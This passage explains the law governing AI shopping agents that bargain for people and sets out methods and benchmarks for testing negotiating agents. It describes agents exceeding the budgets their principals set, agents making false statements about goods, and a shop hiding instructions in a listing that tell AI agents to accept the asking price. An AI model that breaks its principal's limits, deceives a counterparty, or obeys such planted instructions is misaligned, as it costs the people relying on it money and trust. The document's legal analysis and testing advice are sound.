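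| | Status | If the agent does something unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Binding law in 49 states and the District of Columbia | The ordinary law of mistake decides |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Template that countries may enact | The user normally bears the risk, with an optional exception if the other side knew or should have known |
| European Law Institute's model rules | Proposal for legislation | The consumer may not have to answer for actions outside reasonable expectations |

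### Can the buyer escape because her agent overspent?

The American Act has a special rule for errors, but the commissioners specify that it covers only those made by humans. It protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, if the machine gave no chance to correct it. The person must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. When an agent makes the error, the general law of mistake applies, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and one of them didn't follow it.

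American courts rarely release one side from a contract because of its own mistake. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and seriously affect the exchange, and the mistaken side must not have accepted the risk of it. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. The shop had no way of knowing about the buyer's private $500 limit. A buyer who gives an agent only a written instruction to stay under $500 has also arguably accepted the risk that the agent will exceed it.

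Her position might be stronger if the agent had revealed its budget, as many buyers did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The shop would then have seen an agent with a stated limit of $500 accept $540. But people often claim a limit and then go above it, so the shop could reasonably have thought the figure was a bluff.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how hard it can be to prove what the other side knew when computer programs trade with each other. The programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Because they had no knowledge of their own, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer on the winning side had known or believed, and it let the trades stand. That test suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer can't foresee each offer it will make.

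The UNCITRAL text has an optional rule for this problem, Article 8. The seller can't rely on an action by the buyer's agent if two conditions are both met:

- The buyer could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

The $540 bicycle purchase probably fails the second condition, for the same reason as before. It may also fail the first, because according to the guide, the drafters had in mind outcomes the user would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, and an extra $40 may not qualify. A larger overrun would be a better case. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, cites one from Zhu and colleagues' study, in which an agent paid $900 for a phone on a $500 budget.

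Under the first condition, a buyer will also find it harder to claim that she couldn't have expected an agent to break its limits as people learn that agents sometimes do. Publishing failure rates would therefore weaken the protection of people who use unreliable agents.

Article 8 works best against a seller that interferes with the buyer's agent. The guide extends it to outputs affected by third parties or errors. A shop that hides an instruction in its listing to make agents accept any price knows that the buyer doesn't expect the result.

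The European Law Institute's proposal is more generous to consumers. Marie Jull Sørensen, one of its drafters, explained the main provisions in the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations, for example by malfunctioning or overstepping its role. Article 6 is meant to prevent this by keeping the consumer in control, for instance by having her confirm a purchase or letting her object. The buyer could then have stopped the purchase when she saw the price.

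The objection to Article 22 is that it can shift the loss onto an innocent party. If the shop's agent had described the bicycle honestly and the buyer were still released, the seller would lose a sale because of a fault in the buyer's software. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the same event. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the project but warned that some of its provisions might go too far and discourage innovation.

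The supplier of the buyer's agent could also be held responsible. It can test the product and build in a hard limit, which neither the buyer nor the shop can easily do. The UNCITRAL text leaves any claim against the supplier to other law, while the European proposal regulates the contract between consumer and supplier. Under existing law, the buyer's claim for the extra $40 would depend largely on what the supplier promised and what its terms exclude.

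### Could the two sides settle this in advance?

Firms that trade regularly can write their own rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer clauses for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. They note that "unexpected outcome" has no common definition and propose three. The table applies each definition to a business whose agent paid $540 on a $500 budget.

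| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | Does the $540 purchase count? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the limits in the contract between the two firms | Only if that contract contains the $500 limit |
| is one the parties could not reasonably have expected | Unclear |
| departs from the limits the user set under that contract | Probably |

The third definition suits the buyer but makes the seller bear the risk of a limit it may never have seen. The first is fairer to the seller but requires the buyer to reveal its budget, which would weaken the buyer's bargaining position. The buyer could put a higher emergency limit in the contract, such as $600, and keep its real target private.

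The draft also has each firm guarantee that it has set up its agent in line with the contract. These clauses are for dealings between businesses or on a platform both parties use, since a consumer buying one bicycle won't negotiate a framework contract first.

### Who answers for the false statement?

In most cases, the shop answers for what its agent said. The law can't hold the agent responsible, because software has no legal personality and no money. UNCITRAL's Article 7 identifies the person behind an agent's action, normally whoever uses the system for that purpose, but leaves it to other law to decide whether that person is liable. Under Article 10, using an automated system is not in itself an excuse for breaking the law.

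A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline's chatbot had given a human customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

In the bicycle case, the buyer has several possible claims under American law, and they differ in what she must prove about the shop's knowledge.

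She can usually cancel the contract if a false statement was important and she was justified in relying on it, even if the shop made it innocently. She would return the bicycle and get her $540 back, which also undoes the overspending.

She can instead keep the bicycle and claim damages for breach of warranty. A factual statement about goods becomes a promise if it is part of the basis of the bargain, whether or not the seller meant to give a guarantee. If the bicycle would be worth $550 with a sound frame and is worth $250 with the weld, her damages are $300. The shop's written terms could weaken this claim if they say that nothing said in the chat is part of the contract.

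Fraud is harder to prove because it requires knowledge of the falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth. If the shop told its agent to hide the weld, its guilt is clear. If the shop recorded the weld in the agent's instructions and the agent denied there was one, the shop knew about the damage but not about the false statement. If the agent invented the frame's history, nobody at the shop may have known anything. A court might still find the shop reckless if the shop had seen its agent make up such facts before and kept using it.

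UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for deciding what a user of an automated system knows or intends. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances of its use. The drafters dropped the rule and left the matter to judges, so fraud by an agent remains one of the least settled parts of the subject.

All this assumes the agent made a false statement of fact. Puffery, or silence about the weld, would leave the buyer with a weaker case. The two agents' messages may survive as a written record, which would give her an advantage over someone who haggled in person.

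### Does consumer law help when the agent was misled?

Because the seller is a business, consumer law may give the buyer further rights. In the EU and the UK, the most useful is the right to withdraw from an online purchase, which applies whether or not AI was involved. A consumer who buys goods online from a business can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The buyer could return the bicycle just because it cost $540, regardless of what anyone said about the frame. The right doesn't cover purchases from private sellers, and it has other exceptions, including custom-made goods and hotel bookings for particular dates. American law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

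The rules on misleading practices raise the harder question of whose judgement counts. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the test is whether a practice would lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The US Federal Trade Commission asks whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. All three tests are based on a person reading the claim, but in this case only software read it.

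That probably makes little difference for an ordinary lie. These tests look at a claim's likely effect, and a claim that a welded frame has never been damaged would mislead a person too. The rules that bind the buyer also help her. If the law treats her agent's acceptance as her own decision, the shop can hardly argue that its false statement influenced nobody.

Tricks aimed only at machines are harder cases. Suppose the listing contains invisible text telling AI agents to accept the asking price. The text makes no false claim about the bicycle, and the average consumer would never see it. European law also prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' decisions. That prohibition might cover the hidden text, but its test still refers to the average consumer. A short rule treating any manipulation of a consumer's agent as manipulation of the consumer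 would remove the doubt.

Experts disagree about how much European law needs to change. The European Law Institute reviewed the main consumer directives and found them almost ready for automated decisions, needing mostly minor adjustments, according to its announcement, *ELI Provides Framework on the Use of Automated Decision-Making in B2C Context*. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which lobbies for the technology industry, argues that existing law already provides safeguards for automation. It opposes redefining the "average consumer" because it thinks a new definition would be vague.

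The next opportunity to change these rules is the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), CERRE expected the Commission to propose it in the last quarter of 2026. The report focuses on subscriptions, children, addictive design, personalisation and the basic concepts of consumer law. Shopping agents would fit most naturally under the last.

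### Do legal frameworks for these agents exist?

US states had rules on electronic agents before Anthropic was founded, and those rules would probably have covered a bicycle sale negotiated by two Claude agents in San Francisco. Anthropic was therefore wrong about contract formation in the United States when it wrote, in its account of Project Deal, that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Ordinary contract law also deals with most false statements about goods, even though its drafters never considered AI.

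The statement is closer to the truth when one agent negotiates better than the other. Suppose the bicycle is sound, nobody lies and the buyer's agent stays within its budget, but it pays $490 when a better agent would have paid $420. Under contract law, courts don't normally consider whether the price was fair or whether both sides had equally good negotiators. A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable bargain, but a $70 difference is far too small to make this one unconscionable. The EU's rules on unfair contract terms exclude the price itself from review if the contract states it in plain language.

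Some existing and proposed rules deal with parts of the problem. A company that advertises its agent as getting "the best price" could be liable for misleading advertising if the agent usually doesn't. The European Law Institute's proposal would require suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic. It also covers conflicts of interest, such as a supplier that earns a commission from the shop its assistant recommends. Conflict-of-interest rules don't help a user whose agent is loyal but bargains badly.

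Businesses can protect themselves better than consumers can. A clause by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner lets two firms list the systems each may use, so they could agree to use equally capable agents. For consumers, Gilbert + Tobin conclude that companies, consumer authorities and courts will have to work out what "fair dealing" means when agents trade with each other. Individual complaints are unlikely to lead them to do so, since people with weaker agents may not notice they got a worse deal. Regulators could require suppliers to disclose how well their agents bargain, but they would first need a reliable way to measure it.

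## How should a negotiating agent be tested before it is used?

A good test runs an agent through several hundred negotiations against varied counterparts, including some in which the right result is no deal. Testers should report prices, impasses, broken limits and false statements separately, because a single score can rank a bad agent first.

### Why agreement rate misleads

An agent that accepts every offer has an agreement rate of 100%. Suppose three buyer's agents each negotiate for the same ten items, which are worth $100 apiece to the buyer. Six cost the seller $60 each, as in the running example. The other four cost the seller $120 each, so the agents should walk away from them.

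The pushover accepts every seller's first price, which is $95 for the cheaper items and $125 for the others. The hardliner never offers more than $65, and three sellers accept. The steady agent buys the six cheaper items at $80 each and walks away from the rest.

| | Agreement rate | Buyer's share in worthwhile deals | Efficiency | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushover | 100% | 12.5% | 67% | −$7.00 |
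| Hardliner | 30% | 87.5% | 50% | $10.50 |
| Steady agent | 60% | 50% | 100% | $12.00 |

Each column ranks the agents differently. The six worthwhile sales could create $240. The pushover completes all six but also buys four items that cost more than they are worth, which destroys $80 and leaves $160, or 67% of the possible total.

The most useful single number for a principal is the average gain per negotiation, with impasses counted as zero. Efficiency doesn't show how much each side gained. A buyer that paid $99 for each of the six cheaper items and refused the rest would score 100% on efficiency but gain only 60 cents per negotiation.

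Testers should also separate negotiations that have a bargaining range from those that don't, as Bergemann and colleagues did, because a high agreement rate is a bad sign when no deal is worthwhile.

### How TERMS-Bench works

When two language models negotiate, one may get a good price because it is a strong negotiator or because its counterpart is weak. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test released in May 2026 in which a program makes all the counterpart's decisions.

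The agent bargains over one price for up to ten rounds, as buyer or seller. It knows its own limit but not the program's limit, urgency or stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). After its first offer, the program moves part of the way towards its limit each round, with some random noise:

new price = last price − f × (last price − limit) + noise.

If f is 0.3 and there is no noise, a seller with a $60 minimum that has asked for $120 will next ask for $102, then $89.40. f is larger when the program is urgent or conciliatory, and smaller when the program is aggressive or the agent has just made a large concession. An agent that gives way quickly therefore faces a firmer counterpart. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages but can't change its decisions.

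A third of the negotiations have an ordinary bargaining range, a third have the same ranges but a more urgent counterpart, and a third have no bargaining range. The counterpart program comes in six versions. Four combine weak or strong reactions to the agent's offers with messages that either reveal the program's stance or stay neutral. The fifth has noisy prices and unreliable messages, and the sixth is hostile.

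Each agent negotiated 1,800 times, 100 in each of the 18 combinations. It was the buyer in half of these negotiations, and the two sides opened equally often. All the agents faced the same 1,800 starting conditions.

The 13 models were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Zhang and colleagues also tested simple rules under which each offer moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance toward the agent's limit. The table shows six of the models and the best of those rules. A serious violation is an invalid move, or an offer or acceptance outside the agent's limit or the permitted prices.

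| | Agreement rate when a range exists | Share in completed deals | Share with impasses as zero | Negotiations with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 1.50% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0% |
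| Rule that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 0% |

### Weaknesses that a single score hides

Doubao had the highest agreement rate, but a buyer in the running example would pay $79 at its average share, compared with $72 for Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 got the best terms in completed deals, but it sometimes went past its own limit when no worthwhile deal existed. None of those negotiations ended in a deal, so a tester who checked only signed deals would have missed the problem.

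All 13 models got a smaller share when the program's messages revealed its stance than when they stayed neutral. The loss ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, or about $2.50 in the running example. The pricing rules were the same in both cases, so this is stronger evidence than the earlier experiments on tone that words affect price. Zhang and colleagues think that agents concede too much to warm counterparts and respond badly to pressure, but an average loss can't separate the two effects. The loss was smaller when the agents bargained over real Amazon products with a known reference price.

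The agents also had to estimate the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. The newer models' estimates didn't improve over the ten rounds. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates of any model but got only a middling share.

To find out why agents fell short, the researchers calculated near-optimal play by working backwards from the last round, then gave the agents extra information. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap to near-optimal play when given the correct odds for each possible type of counterpart, but closed all of it when told the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance. GPT-4o-mini closed 2% of its gap even with those true values, so its main weakness is choosing what to do.

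The ranking also changed with difficulty. Harder negotiations had narrower ranges, tougher counterparts or more time pressure on the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall, but its share fell from 78% at the easiest of five levels to 45% at the hardest, where it came fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro, fifth overall, came first at the hardest level with 51%.

In a separate test, agents had to use the resale value, the costs and the size of the order to work out whether a deal was profitable. GPT-4o-mini had never broken a stated limit in the main test, but 32.6% of the deals it closed here lost money. It made similar mistakes in Liang and Xu's supply chain.

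The TERMS-Bench ranking depends partly on the rules of the program that plays the counterpart. The program becomes firmer when an agent concedes quickly, which real counterparts may not do. The order of the models barely changed when the test used the Amazon products, but the program was the same.

### A tournament with rivals

One-on-one tests leave out rivals competing for the same customer. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) included them by simulating a freight market in which nine programs acted as shippers and nine as trucking companies. The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops negotiation software.

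Two of the nine programs follow hand-written rules, and one searches for good offers by sampling the counterpart's possible limits. Two are optimisers, which calculate the offer with the highest expected gain, and two learned to imitate an optimiser. The last two learned through reinforcement learning, one while negotiating alone and the other while competing with rivals.

Every shipper bargained with every trucking company at the same time, with six turns each. Software then paired them up, favouring the cheapest company for each shipper and the best-paying shipper for each company. A company could therefore agree a price and still end up without a load. The researchers ran 400 rounds with nine programs on each side, 432 with only seven shippers, and another 432 with only seven trucking companies.

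The table shows how five programs did as trucking companies. The margin is the price minus the route's reference price, and a round without a load counts as zero.

| | Rounds with a load, nine shippers | Rounds with a load, seven shippers | Average margin, nine shippers | Average margin, seven shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 93% | 94% | −$45.80 | −$62.10 |
| Optimiser | 80% | 69% | $83.50 | $64.40 |
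| Imitator | 79% | 62% | $98.50 | $65.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, alone | 62% | 16% | $90.40 | $40.80 |
| Reinforcement learning, with rivals | 92% | 92% | $28.70 | $36.40 |

The simple rule won the most loads and got the worst prices, much like the pushover. The program that had trained alone did well with nine shippers but won few loads when customers were scarce. During training, it had never lost an agreed deal to a cheaper rival.

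The program that had trained with rivals kept winning loads but earned little. As a shipper, it opened close to the highest price it could pay, and counterparts accepted at once. The researchers attribute this to training that gave it no information about how its other negotiations were going, but they haven't retrained it to check.

### Language models against three fixed rivals

The same researchers tested nine open language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model played 40 rounds in each role. It competed against three rivals (the simple rule, an optimiser and an imitator) for deals with four other programs, so it never bargained with its rivals directly.

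The language models did significantly worse than the optimiser or the imitator in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. They did significantly worse than the simple rule in ten comparisons and better in four. Two of those four better results came from models that rarely traded. DeepSeek-R1 70B got a load in only one of its 40 rounds as a trucking company, so it averaged −$0.40 while the simple rule averaged −$60.90.

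DeepSeek-R1 70B failed because its calls took about 92 seconds on average and the software stopped them at 90. It ran on one workstation whose graphics card couldn't hold the whole model, and better hardware might have changed the result. Smaller models sometimes lost a negotiation because of formatting errors. DeepSeek-R1 7B, for instance, tried three times to accept an offer but included a price in a field that had to be empty.

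Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper, $1,264 compared with $1,163 for the simple rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance. All nine models are small or mid-sized by current standards, and each had only one set of instructions. In TERMS-Bench, much stronger models comfortably beat simple rules, but those rules were cruder than the tournament's optimisers. Neither study tested a flagship model against a well-built optimiser.

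### A test plan

A tester should start with goods like those the agent will trade, assign each side a limit, and leave no bargaining range in about a third of the cases. Both TERMS-Bench and Bergemann and colleagues' tournament used that proportion. The agent should then face several counterparts:

- a copy of itself, since the other side may use the same model
- other models, including a stronger one, because some agents break their limits only against strong counterparts
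- a program with known rules, which makes failures easier to explain
- an unfamiliar counterpart that nobody used while developing the agent
- a dishonest counterpart that invents rival offers, hides faults and slips instructions into its messages

The unfamiliar counterpart matters because an agent can become too specialised, as Liu, Chen and colleagues' profit-trained buyer did.

Swapping roles separates an agent's skill from the advantage of its role. Suppose agent A sells to agent B at $88 in the running example, and B sells to A at $84. The average price is $86, which is $6 above the $80 midpoint, so the seller's role is worth $6. A's greater skill moves the price another $2 in its favor in each role. An agent that will only buy should be tested mostly as a buyer, but a smaller set of tests with the roles reversed is still useful for this comparison. Each side should also make the first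 offer half the time.

The same negotiations should include a simple rule-based negotiator. According to de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, Dave de Jonge showed in 2022 that MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent, beat the strongest entrants from four years of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. A language model that can't beat such a negotiator isn't worth paying for, unless the principal needs it to carry on the conversation.

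Software should check every offer against the agent's limit, including offers the other side refuses. It should also flag false claims about budgets or rival offers. A person should read a sample of transcripts for other false statements and record bluffs separately from invented facts. Testers should count timeouts and formatting errors separately, because a faster server or a small software change may fix them.

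Finding no breaches of an agent's limits in testing is reassuring only if the test is large. If an agent breaks no limits in n independent negotiations, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This upper bound is 1% after 300 negotiations and about 0.17% after 1,800. At a rate of 0.17%, there would be about 170 breaches in 100,000 purchases.

### How many negotiations are enough?

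Detecting a small difference in price between two agents takes hundreds of deals. The usual formula for the number each agent needs is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

The margin of error that Zhang and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.6 implies that its results had a standard deviation of about a quarter of the bargaining range. In the running example, the range is $40, so the standard deviation is $10 and the variance is 100. A 2% difference on an $80 price is $1.60. Detecting a difference that small takes about 613 completed deals per agent (2 × 7.84 × 100/2.56). If the range were $20 and prices still averaged $80, about 153 would be enough.

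Testing both agents on the same items reduces the number of items needed. If the two agents' prices for the same item have a correlation of 0.5, about 306 items are enough, with each agent negotiating once per item. The items should be different, because repeating one sale 306 times would show only which agent is better at that sale.

Impasses increase the number of negotiations a test needs. Suppose both agents close 75% of their deals and gain about $20 on each, and the tester counts each impasse as a gain of zero. The variance rises to 150 and the $1.60 difference shrinks to $1.20 per negotiation, so the test needs about 1,630 separate negotiations per agent.

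Many published comparisons are much smaller. Zhu and colleagues found that weak buyers paid about 2% more, based on 39 matched cases. With as much variation as in this example, a sample of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 5.6% or more.

### What simulations leave out

One-off tests can't show whether an agent learns from repeated dealings with the same supplier. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. The agents bought stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. A program set the suppliers' prices, partly because a persuasive agent could talk a language-model supplier into selling below its minimum.

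GPT-5.6 Sol ended the year with the most money, about ¥1.43 million on average, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but only near the middle on profit. Some fraudulent suppliers agreed to an ordinary price and then delivered only 60% to 70% of the goods. A buyer that negotiates a price of $70 per item but receives 65% of its order has paid about $108 for each item it received. A test that ends when the agents agree would still count this as a good deal for the buyer.

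The agents made 8,647 repeat purchases of the same product from the same honest supplier. The supplier's minimum price never changed, so an agent that remembered its best earlier price could have started bargaining from there. But 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining prices down over the year. Fan and colleagues work for Alibaba, and the model they found best at improving over time was Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview.

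These suppliers didn't learn to exploit the agent, but real ones might. A tester could let a counterpart study a few hundred of the agent's past negotiations and then measure how much worse the agent's prices become. Reputation is harder to simulate. In most tests, a counterpart that catches a lie can't refuse to deal with the agent next month or warn other sellers.

Simulations also assign the principal's preferences, so they don't test how well the agent learns real ones. Testers can check that with a ranking exercise like the one in Anthropic's book swap. The agent could then make small real purchases for a few months, with a person approving each one, while the principal tracks returns, complaints and suppliers that stop replying.
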